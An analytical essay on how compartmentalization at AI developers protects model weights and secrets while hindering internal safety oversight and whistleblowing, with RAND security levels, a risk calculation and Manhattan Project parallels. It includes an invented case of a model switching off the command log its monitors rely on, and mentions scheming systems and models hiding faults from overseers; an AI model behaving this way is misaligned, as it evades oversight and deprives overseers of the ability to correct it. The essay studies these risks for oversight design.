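# Compartmentalization at AI developers and its effect on internal safety oversight and whistleblowing

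## Who guards secrets and who judges risk inside an AI developer

Compartmentalization is the practice of dividing an organisation's sensitive information into parts and giving people access only to the parts their work requires. Governments have long used it to protect military and intelligence secrets. AI developers, meaning here the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use it mainly to guard against theft and leaks. These companies also employ or appoint people to judge whether their models are dangerous, and the access rules restrict some of the information those people need. Rules meant to stop spies can therefore also keep information from auditors, or leave an employee who wants to report a danger with only part of the evidence.

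### Four kinds of secret

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, compares the reported $78 million cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 with the estimated cost of using it, which is half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief can also run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, which is why foreign intelligence services and criminal groups might want the weights as much as a business rival would.

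Algorithmic secrets are unpublished training methods that would let a rival build a comparable model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply a stolen method can use it, so the most likely beneficiaries are competing companies and states, though a thief without those resources could sell it. Methods are also much easier to smuggle out than the weights of a leading model, which fill terabytes, because some of the most valuable methods can be explained in a short conversation.

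The third kind of secret is what unreleased models can do: their test scores, any new skill at hacking or biology, and how much of the company's own research they now perform. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that such details can alert competitors to a new training run well before release and push them to speed up their own work. A spy might also learn which model is worth stealing, but nobody can build or run a model from its test scores.

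Another kind of secret is information about incidents and safety failures, such as a model that cheated on its tests, a safeguard that broke, or a safety procedure that someone skipped. An attacker or a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could exploit a detailed account of a hole in the company's monitoring. Charnock and colleagues observe that a description of how a company trains a model to behave well generally reveals no specific weak point, whereas the design of a particular monitor may. They also list damage to the company's reputation among the reasons a developer might withhold such material. For incidents and safety failures, reputation will often be a bigger reason than security.

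In practice the four overlap. A report on a failed monitor may explain how the monitor works, and a surprising test score may hint at a new training method. Someone who wants to restrict a whole document can usually point to a paragraph in it that does need restricting.

### How developers control access

Least privilege is the most general of the controls. The *least privilege* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as giving each user, and each program acting for a user, the minimum access that the assigned task requires. A researcher who studies how a model answers medical questions can send it prompts through an internal tool without having permission to open the file that holds its weights. This hardly limits her work, since, as RAND notes, most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights.

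Under the need-to-know rule, information goes only to people whose work requires it, whatever their seniority or trustworthiness. In government usage, according to NIST's *need-to-know* entry, an authorised holder of the information decides whether someone else requires it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who helps choose training data and wants to learn how another team's secret training recipe depends on that data. She asks her manager, the manager asks the other team's lead, and the lead sends a summary but not the recipe itself.

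A compartment is a project or body of information open only to people on a named list. NIST defines compartmentalization as a way of controlling access more finely than ranked levels such as "secret" and "top secret" can. In a stricter version of Dr. Chen's story, the recipe belongs to a compartment with the codeword ALPINE, while she works in one called SUMMIT. The company formally admits people to a compartment, or "reads them in", and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement for that compartment alone. The meaning of the codewords is also secret. When Dr. Chen asks her question, someone inside ALPINE writes a sanitised answer and sends it through a logged channel. In the strictest version, she does not know who works in ALPINE.

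Under multi-party authorization, nobody can open a sensitive asset without another person's approval. For example, an engineer who needs to move a model's weights to a new group of servers writes down the reason, a colleague approves the request, and the permission expires when the job ends. A 2024 plan on the web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk, includes much the same steps.

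An insider-threat programme adds vetting, monitoring and investigation to catch employees who steal, leak or sabotage. Software tracks what each employee normally opens and alerts the security team to unusual activity, such as when someone who reads a dozen documents a day downloads four hundred on a Sunday. Someone then investigates the reason.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organising principle for protecting algorithmic secrets. It is meant to reduce both the number of places where the secrets are held and the number of people with complete knowledge of them. The second aim makes oversight difficult, because a person judging the risk of a model may need something close to complete knowledge of that model. The study lists whistleblower protection among its basic measures, but this protection is meant for staff who report security concerns, including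 abuses by insiders. Those concerns are different from an employee's concern that the model itself is dangerous.

### The people who judge risk

Internal oversight is scrutiny of risk by people within the organisation. Not every developer has all of the roles below, and one person may fill two of them.

| Who | What they judge | What they must see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | Why a model misbehaves, and whether it will do so again | The model itself, at length; records of its behaviour; enough of its training history to look for a cause |
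| Evaluators | What a model can do, and how dangerous that is | The newest version, including one without safeguards; computing time; earlier results |
| Internal auditors | Whether the company followed its own rules | Approvals, exceptions, access logs and incident records, across projects |
| Safety committees | Whether to use or release a model, and on what conditions | Full findings, including disagreements among staff, and the plans for the model's use |
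| Directors | Whether management is handling the risk | Which models exist, the main findings, unresolved disputes, and some route to staff that does not run through management |
| Trustees | Whether the directors and managers are keeping to the company's purpose | Much the same as directors, plus the means to have an outsider check it |
| Ordinary staff who notice something | Whether what they saw is wrong | The company's rules and safety promises, enough context to recognise an anomaly, and a person they may tell |

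Anthropic has an unusual overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management and has oversight powers. In April 2026, the company amended its policy to require regular briefings for the trustees.

Charnock and colleagues listed what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. The list is mostly meant for outsiders, but it also works quite well as a checklist for insiders. It covers capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Some items are practical, such as how long a model typically works without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has deliberately tried to make the model fool its monitors. A committee member who cannot answer those questions about a model is in a poor position to approve its use.

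The last row of the table is the hardest to provide for. Need-to-know rules give people the information their assigned work requires, and ordinary employees are not assigned to notice problems. An evaluator can at least argue that a test result falls within her job, but a data-centre engineer who has a bad feeling about a model has no such argument and is not entitled to any more information.

### Internal deployment

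Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the model is ever released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that make them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Companies use these models for tasks such as writing the code that trains the next model, generating its training data, and carrying out safety research.

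Public release of a model produces evidence about it, because users complain about it, academics and competitors test it, and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts this with internal use, which produces no such evidence even though the model may be running with fewer restraints. Developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model change experimental code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what they can do.

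Outsiders get some view of internal models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires quarterly summaries of the risk from internal use, though Kwon and Casper note that it does not require the underlying test data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal models at four companies in 2026 because the companies gave it access. Both the summaries and METR's examination depend heavily on what the developer hands over. Employees are therefore the first to see what an internal model does, and they may be the only ones if the company retires the model without releasing it. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerously widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. Hardly anyone outside the two companies can check those fears against how the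 models behave.

### One finding, from the engineer to the board

In an invented case, a company is developing a model in a compartment with the codeword HERON, to which sixty people have access. The model already repairs some of the company's own software. An engineer reviewing the overnight tests finds that in 9 of 300 runs, the model, when told to fix a broken program, also switched off the log that records its commands.

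She may never see this if her permissions cover the scores but not the transcripts. She would see 300 repaired programs and think the overnight run had gone well. Her permissions follow the principle of least privilege, and whoever set them probably thought her job was to keep the tests running.

Suppose she does read the transcripts. The colleague who could best interpret them studies models that evade monitoring, but he is not on the HERON list. She cannot properly describe the behaviour to him without revealing that the model exists. Under need-to-know rules, she can discuss it with him only if the head of the project agrees to read him in, and the finding threatens the project head's own schedule.

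Once inside, he wants to repeat the test several thousand times, including some runs on a version of HERON with its safeguards removed. Using that version requires a second person's approval. If the approver takes three days to reply, the inquiry stalls even though the approver hasn't objected to it. Three days can be long compared with the time allowed for testing. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of its Mythos Preview model before putting it into wide internal use.

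He also wants to know the cause. Perhaps a recent change in training rewarded HERON for finishing quickly, and keeping the log slows it down. But the training recipe belongs to another compartment so, like Dr. Chen, he gets a summary. He could describe his investigation only in outline, so the summary's writer had to guess which details mattered to it.

So he checks older projects for the same behaviour, and his requests now resemble those of someone stealing secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat a pattern of requests across several compartments as a warning sign in itself, which is sensible for catching spies. The security team may clear the matter up in an hour, but he may still decide to ask for less next time.

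The finding reaches the safety committee as a two-page memo. Some members are not on the HERON list, so their copies omit the model's codeword, the 9 runs in 300 and the description of the log. These members read only that a model in development showed irregular logging. The committee then votes on whether HERON may continue repairing software, and several voters do not know that the memo is about HERON. An auditor who later wants to check what the committee saw will need the original memo, which is inside the compartment.

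Management can keep HERON from directors without any rule forbidding access, simply by leaving it off the board's agenda. A board that does not know HERON exists will not ask for the memo. Trustees are in the same position, and they meet the company's staff even less often than directors do. Kwon and Casper describe the same circular problem for regulators, who need information to oversee a company but can compel it only through oversight.

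If the engineer hears nothing, she could turn to whistleblowing, which means reporting the danger to someone inside or outside the company who can act on it. She would then be giving compartment material to someone not on the list. She would also be arguing from only the evidence the company let her see, and anyone with a fuller view could tell her, truthfully or not, that the rest explains what she saw.

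Two of the obstacles along this route protect the version of HERON without safeguards and the training recipe, which a thief could use to build or run a model. The others conceal the model's existence, its behaviour and the company's discussion of that behaviour. None of the people in the table needs to take away a copy of the weights, although researchers who study a model's inner workings need tools that read them. Overseers sometimes need algorithmic secrets, often only in part, but they need nearly all the information about capabilities and incidents. For each of the four kinds of secret, the question is whether security requires a developer to withhold it from its own overseers, or whether they could see it without making theft much easier.

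## Arguments for and against restricting what staff can see

The main argument for restricting access is that it helps prevent theft of the model. RAND's 2024 study of model weights makes this argument in the most detail, and later writers have largely adopted its vocabulary. The main argument against is that staff need to see a model to find out what is wrong with it.

### The case from theft

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six industry security experts, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two insider-threat specialists. The researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five kinds of attacker. They defined five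 security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with the defences needed against a stronger attacker than the last.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it means for staff |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees can reach the weights, and a log records who did |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | Weights stay on servers and off laptops, but the whole relevant development team may use them |
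| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Caps on the number of people with access, approval by two people for changes to sensitive code, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading state agencies | No phones near the weights, occasional integrity tests, a security team that can veto other plans |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest state agencies | Weights sit in extreme isolation, and nobody works with them alone |

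The levels all rest on expert judgment. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state agency.

RAND's security levels don't cover insiders until SL3, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. A foreign agency can bribe or threaten an employee, or get its own candidate hired. A hacker who takes over an employee's laptop gains all of that employee's access, so each person with access is a possible way in, even if they are honest.

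RAND's remedy is partly to give fewer people access to the weights. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The experts disagreed sharply about these numbers. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to perhaps the low tens of people, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

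Limiting how much data each researcher can take out makes it harder to steal a model, but the number of researchers with access still matters. RAND suggests an allowance of one gigabyte of output per researcher per month. At that rate, one thief would need about 83 years to take a one-terabyte model, while a hacker who controlled fifty researchers' accounts would need 20 months. RAND also advises companies to assume that a useful copy could be at least ten times smaller than the stored model, which would cut the hacker's time to two months.

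These caps apply only to the weights, so they do not stop safety staff from prompting a model or seeing test scores and incident reports. Among safety staff, the caps most restrict interpretability researchers, who study a model's inner workings. Popular software for their work gives them full access to the weights, and RAND notes that none of its approved ways of working allow this.

RAND also says that at SL4, employees should know whom to tell about suspected illegitimate access, including the FBI if a senior company official is involved, but this instruction covers only theft.

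### The highest level, and where companies stand

In a 2024 study, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposed a national programme to achieve SL5 that included personnel security.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted rules in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a task force that includes security engineers from the leading developers, and they want companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They are planning for an attacker equivalent to a thousand specialists working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars.

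Their draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels. Staff at the lowest level sign an ordinary nondisclosure agreement, while those at the highest undergo interviews and intensive monitoring and accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The weights stay in "weight enclaves", sealed areas inside a network with no outside connection. Interpretability researchers must work in these enclaves, where they can't write and run code interactively and every program must pass testing before it runs. These rules would seriously hinder their research, which proceeds by trying something, looking at the result and trying something else.

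The rules on buildings affect many more people. People can use the wider network only from secure zones, and only those at the highest sensitivity level may enter these zones without an escort. A director would need an escort to read a test result that nobody had exported, and the company would log the visit. Thiergart and colleagues also count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, since a rival could use them to train an imitation.

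The draft reproduces NIST guidance on insider threats, which lists "ongoing patterns of disgruntled behavior" and conflicts with colleagues among the signs that can precede insider crimes. Some evidence for watching behaviour comes from a US Defense Department report, cited by RAND, on employees convicted of taking secrets. In almost 40 percent of cases, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest. But an employee who has spent months telling her manager that a model is unsafe may also look disgruntled.

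Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe still tighter controls for algorithmic secrets. At their fourth level, a company reviews employees' social media posts, requires them to report relationships, and plants false information to trace leaks. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. They acknowledge that this restriction is particularly hard in AI, where researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields. Only one of the twenty experts in their study had expertise in AI safety, so the harm to oversight may have received less attention than the harm to productivity.

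There are few public estimates of companies' security levels. In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that most were between SL2 and SL3. They have probably improved since. Anthropic's security team had already grown from two part-timers to a few dozen people in two years. In March 2026, though, Thiergart and colleagues still treated SL5 as a goal some years off. Ladish expected commercial incentives to get companies to SL3 and perhaps a few to SL4. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of a company's budget, putting any company that paid for it at a disadvantage.

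Some defences against the theft of model weights do not require limiting how many staff have access. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) presents a method of checking a model's outputs, intended to help move a company from SL3 towards SL4. With this method, stealing the weights covertly should take days or years instead of minutes or hours. Each such improvement weakens the case for restricting what staff can see.

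### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, argued the opposite in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought there was a good chance a company would train it before 2030.

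He estimated that the public typically learned of a new capability three to nine months after it first existed inside a company. He expected a longer delay with AGI because the company's leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up, and possibly a government shutdown. They would also need fewer people, because the AI would be doing much of the research. Only leadership, security staff, and a few siloed teams would know about the newest systems.

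That leaves a few dozen people to make the systems trustworthy and check whether they have succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected US executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. They would have to decide, for example, whether a system that behaves well is only pretending, or whether to spend months retraining it so that researchers could monitor its thoughts, even though it is probably fine.

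Kokotajlo expects the White House to be involved because this would protect the project from whistleblowers. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would also hesitate to consult outside scientists, since any of them might leak.

He concludes that the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. Some faults in an AI system can safely wait to be fixed, but others lead the system to prevent people from noticing or fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions, a single fault of this second kind could be catastrophic. Even if the system were aligned, the handful of people controlling it would be tempted to use it to keep or extend their power.

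Kokotajlo argues that secrecy would bring little benefit because he expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, much as the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress did not.

Kokotajlo used to believe that openness was dangerous because it would set off an intense race, which the developer most willing to cut corners would win. He thought the best protection was for well-intentioned people to reach AGI first. He changed his mind partly because rivals now seemed to be racing about as hard as they could, so announcements would not speed them up much. He had also come to think that even well-intentioned people would be tempted to abuse the power AGI would give them. Finally, he had treated openness as all or nothing, a choice between publishing weights and code and developing AI in a silo.

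Kokotajlo's compromise would keep the weights away from terrorists while telling the public what the latest systems can do. Companies would publish their best internal test scores once their models passed some threshold. They would let at least ten thousand outside researchers use internal models under heavy monitoring, and would publish a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the system is not endangering people. Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in the argument, and is even less confident in these particular policies.

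### Testing the premises

Kokotajlo's "few dozen" is a prediction, and some later events have gone against it, such as METR's examination of internal models at four companies and Anthropic's sharing of unredacted risk reports with staff. But RAND's caps on access to model weights, which range from 20 to 100 people, are close to the size of his silo. A company that applied those caps to everything it knew about a model would create his scenario while believing it was following good security advice.

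AI systems might do some of the checking, so that a few dozen people could review as much as several hundred do now. Stix and colleagues warn that a company doing this might unknowingly replace its safety researchers with a scheming system, meaning one that covertly pursues its own goals.

Whether rivals will find out anyway depends on the company's security level. At the level Ladish estimated in 2024, a determined state could probably break in, and hiding test results from colleagues would do little to stop it. At SL5, rivals would be much less likely to find out. Secrecy is also more likely to work against criminals and smaller competitors, who have fewer spies. Knowing that a model exists is very different from having its weights. Kokotajlo accepts this, and argues only that China would learn little new from published capabilities and safety cases.

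The best reply to him is that theft is itself a safety failure, because it can quickly undo the benefit of even excellent internal oversight. Ladish's research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model with public weights, for a few hundred dollars. Someone who steals a far more capable model can do the same, and is unlikely to use it as carefully as its developer planned to.

Kokotajlo's earlier view also still has some merit. Charnock and colleagues think that details of internal models can push competitors to speed up. Kokotajlo says that rivals are already going as fast as they can, but he gives no measurement. Giving ten thousand outside researchers access, as he suggests, is also a risk. RAND lists distillation, training an imitation on a model's answers, as one way to steal a model, and a distiller would be harder to spot among that many legitimate users.

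Having more critics does not necessarily improve decisions. Kokotajlo concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions, though more people would take part in the conversation. Security controls offer some protection against abuse of power. For example, multi-party authorization can stop one executive from secretly altering a model, but it can't stop a group of executives who approve one another's requests.

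### Restricted access with selective disclosure

Stix and colleagues, nearly all of them at the research organisation Apollo Research, would combine access limits with disclosure. They reviewed the rules for other dangerous work, focusing on biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides. The rules in those fields often limit who may handle the material and also provide for disclosing safety-critical information to selected people.

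For AI, they recommend that companies set tiers of access according to need, perhaps with security clearances. Two new bodies, an oversight board and a deployment team, would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the rules. Before using a new system internally, the company would give cleared staff and relevant government agencies a document describing the system's capabilities, test results and safety measures.

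It matters who clears the staff, because management could exclude a known sceptic by saying that she has no need to know. Sharing the document with several agencies would offer some protection if the White House had become an ally of the company's leaders.

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes an internal audit team that checks whether the company's risk management works. The team reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee, and does not answer to management. In the common model that Schuett adopts, the people who build a product are responsible for its risks, and specialists advise and challenge them. The auditors stay out of that work so that they can judge it independently. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

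In the invented HERON case, some members of the safety committee voted without knowing that the model had switched off its command log. An auditor could compare the original memo with the members' copies and tell the board what the copies left out, without needing to understand why the model switched off the log.

Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are mostly correlations from other kinds of company, and Schuett found no study of the practice at leading AI developers. Schuett also acknowledges that audit slows things down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. Compartmentalization adds a further problem, because an auditor who has to ask the head of a project for access is not very independent of that project. The board would need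 to grant her access itself.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake in the choice of headcount. Suppose that n people can see everything about a model. Each independently has a chance q of noticing and reporting a danger, and a chance r of leaking. Then:

- chance of at least one warning = 1 − (1 − q)^n
- chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − r)^n

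Let q be 0.02 and r be 0.001. The last two columns of the table change the assumptions about warnings, as explained below.

| People with access | Leak | Warning, if people judge independently | Warning, if all share a blind spot half the time | Warning, if it needs facts from two compartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 45% | 35% | 7% |
| 100 | 10% | 87% | 49% | 40% |
| 150 | 14% | 95% | 50% | 61% |
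| 500 | 39% | nearly 100% | 50% | 99% |

Cutting access from 500 people to 30 lowers the leak risk from 39% to 3%, but it also lowers the chance of a warning from near certainty to 45%. Stopping at 150 people would lower the leak risk by 25 percentage points and the chance of a warning by only about 5. Cutting further to 30 lowers the leak risk by another 11 points but the chance of a warning by 50.

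A defender of small groups can fairly object that the remaining 30 would not be average employees. If each had a 14% chance of noticing and reporting the danger, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them would do so. Specialists whose job is to look for danger might reach 14% each, but 30 people chosen to keep the training run going probably would not.

The least realistic assumption is that people give warnings independently, since colleagues read the same reports and rely on the same tests. Suppose that half the time everyone shares a blind spot and nobody gives a warning, and that the rest of the time each person has a 4% chance of giving one, which keeps the average at 2%. The chance of at least one warning then never rises above 50%, however many people have access. Cutting access from 500 people to 30 lowers that chance by only about 15 percentage points, so the cut looks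 better than it does under independence.

But a small group under one manager and one deadline is more likely to share a blind spot. If the 30 still share a blind spot half the time but the 500 do so only a tenth of the time, the chance that someone notices and reports the danger is 35% for the 30 and 90% for the 500. Who joins also matters. When a group shares a blind spot half the time, raising its size from 150 to 500 adds about a tenth of a percentage point to that chance. Adding one outside specialist who does not share the blind spot, and who has a 14% chance of noticing and reporting the danger, adds about seven points.

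Compartments can also hide a problem by separating the facts needed to recognise it. Suppose staff in one compartment know that HERON sometimes switches off its command log, and staff in another know that the company's monitoring system reads only that log. The behaviour may look like a bug to people who do not know about the monitoring. The table's last column assumes that staff are split evenly between the two compartments, that each person has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting their compartment's fact, and that somebody always compares the reports. With thirty people, this produces a warning only 7% of the time.

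If the reports reach the same desk only one time in four, the chance falls to about 2% for 30 people and 25% for 500. Extra staff cannot raise it above 25%, because the reports can be compared only when they reach the same desk. Three overseers who can see into both compartments, each with a 14% chance of making the connection, would catch the danger about 36% of the time and add about 0.3 percentage points to the leak risk. The strictest level that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe rules out such overseers for the top compartments.

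### Test results without weights

The calculation assumes that everyone has the same access, but a company could let 30 people reach the weights and 150 people, including those 30, read test results and incident records. With the same invented numbers, the risk of a weight leak stays at 3% and the chance of a warning rises to 95%, provided the danger is visible in the records. The chance that someone leaks something is still 14%, but the additional 120 people can leak only records.

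Leaked records can still do harm, but the company could remove the technical details of a broken monitor and leave in the fact that it failed. It could also guard against imitation by limiting how many transcripts it shares, since a committee can learn a lot from a few hundred and a rival who wants to train a good copy will usually want far more. Under the SL5 draft, most overseers would need an escort to read the records unless someone exported them from the secure zone.

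Some overseers need to do more than read. Evaluators can run their tests through an interface that does not let them copy the weights. Interpretability researchers need the weights themselves, so they would be among the 30. If a danger showed up only in the model's inner workings, the chance of a warning would therefore still be about 45%, and the other 120 people would have to rely on what those researchers told them.

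The records also have to include the finding itself. The HERON committee members who read only that a model had shown "irregular logging" received a test result that left out the 9 runs in 300. A company cannot justify withholding those runs from them, or from a director or trustee, by the need to protect the weights. It would have to argue that those particular people might tip off a rival or help an attacker.

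## What secret government programmes show about secrecy and dissent

Kokotajlo cited the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as an example of secrecy that kept out Congress but not Soviet spies. Enough of the project's records are now open to check how well the comparison holds. US intelligence agencies and the regulator of American nuclear power plants later faced the same conflict and wrote rules for it. The agencies had to let employees report wrongdoing that they could not describe in public, and the regulator had to stop locks and guards from getting in the way of reactor operators.

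### Groves's compartments

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army, wanted each person to know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". According to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, the secrecy was meant to keep Germany and Japan from learning of the bomb, speeding up their own work, or sending spies and saboteurs, and to let the Allies use the weapon by surprise. Groves also thought that compartmentalization made people more efficient, since they could not spend time on other people's problems.

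Civilian research managers had used compartments, mainly in laboratories, before the Army took over the atomic bomb project, but the Army extended them to nearly everything. Managers cut up factory blueprints so that nobody could tell what a plant was for. They gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what it made. Laboratories needed written agreements to exchange information. One agreement, from June 1943, covered the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which worked on reactors, and Los Alamos, which designed the bomb. It named the people who could talk to each other and the subjects they had to avoid. For the most sensitive questions, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

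Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the project, told Congress after the war that compartments had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He said that people in different compartments held the two facts that together would have shown that enough uranium-235 could be produced for a weapon. In the HERON calculation, too, nobody could recognise the danger without facts from two compartments. The eighteen months is Szilard's guess, and he had quarrelled with Groves for years. But Groves's own scientific adviser also worried that the June 1943 rules might be too strict, and the physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly because of the secrecy. James Franck, a senior Chicago scientist, conceded in 1945 that the officers had needed to be unrelenting, but said that the policy had wasted talent and time. Compartments probably did delay the bomb, but nobody has a good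 estimate of how long.

### What the compartments did against spies

The project's counterintelligence staff found about a hundred instances of espionage but could not trace any to Germany or Japan. The secrecy may have worked against the enemies it was designed for, although finding none of their spies is weak evidence that there were none.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy failed against the Soviet Union. Employees of the Berkeley laboratory were passing information to the Soviets by early 1943. A Soviet agent obtained considerable technical material from the Chicago laboratory before the FBI noticed him in April 1944. The most useful leaks came from Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team, learned much of what he later gave the Soviets. The project's security staff did not discover the spying at Los Alamos until after the war.

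Need-to-know limits what a spy can learn outside his own job, but Fuchs's job was to work on the bomb. A defender of strict compartments could reply that Los Alamos was also the most open site. Oppenheimer had insisted on weekly scientific meetings there, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes as an exception to the rule for everyone else. Fuchs might have learned less without them. But Los Alamos also held the secrets most worth stealing, and the stricter sites leaked too, so the record does not show how much the meetings weakened secrecy.

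Kokotajlo's comparison is mostly accurate. Groves applied his rule to members of Congress. Officials briefed three House leaders only in February 1944, when the project needed at least $600 million for the coming year, and four senators that June. These leaders then helped hide the spending from their colleagues. In February 1945, Congressman Albert Engel demanded information about rumours of waste. The secretary of war and another congressman persuaded him not to object on the House floor by promising him a visit to some of the project's outlying sites.

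A few legislators learned about the atomic bomb before it was used, because Groves needed Congress to fund the project. A company's directors also approve its spending, but they may approve computing power for research in general without learning which model will use it.

The official history also records that American officials found compartmentalization a convenient excuse for withholding information from their British allies. The rule had a security purpose, but people could also cite it when they wanted to withhold something for other reasons.

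### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Groves wanted to hear some kinds of bad news. He later testified that anyone who thought something would delay the bomb by even a day had a duty to telephone him. He also overruled his security officers to clear Oppenheimer, who had a history of Communist associations, because he considered him essential. Groves made exceptions to compartmentalization and clearance rules when they threatened the schedule. Scientists who questioned how the government would use the bomb had a much harder time.

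In June 1945, seven Chicago scientists led by Franck wrote a report against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. They feared this would start an arms race, and they proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited area first. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, untruthfully told him that Stimson was away. Franck left it with an assistant, and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note criticising it for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report. Eugene Rabinowitch, its main author, later said it was like living behind a soundproof wall, because scientists could write to Washington or go there and talk to someone, but they never got a reaction.

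Szilard tried a petition next. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine colleagues in Chicago signed it with him. In a covering letter to colleagues, he argued that the public did not know what choice it faced, so only the people working on the project could form an opinion and declare it. Employees who know about an unreleased AI model are in much the same position.

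At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Army produced uranium, at least 67 scientists signed their own version of the petition before military authorities stopped it from circulating, arguing that it implied the project had a usable bomb. Groves's compartments had already limited the number of possible signers because many workers did not know they were making a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

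*The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, by Howard Gest, a chemist who signed at Oak Ridge, recounts what happened to the papers. Szilard's colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and on 19 July he gave the petition to Compton, with a copy in a sealed envelope for whoever was authorised to open the president's mail. Compton sent the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent them to Groves on 25 July. They reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, but an assistant put them in a secret file and Truman never saw them.

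In his covering letter, Nichols told Groves that the papers generally supported the plans for using the bomb. He relied on a poll of scientists in Chicago, of whom 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Another 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance for Japan to surrender before full use. Nichols later added these together to report that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News and World Report* instead counted the same 46% among the 72% who wanted a demonstration, in Japan or America, and a chance for Japan to surrender first. Someone who saw only Nichols's summary could not have known that most of the scientists wanted to delay full use.

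Security was a plausible reason for stopping the petition at Oak Ridge, since workers could have learned from it what they were building. But security does not explain why a petition addressed to the president stayed in a file, because everyone on its route already knew about the bomb. Gordon Arneson, an Army captain, recorded the reasons in 1946, and none of them concerned security. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to express their views through a panel of senior colleagues, and that the president was out of the country.

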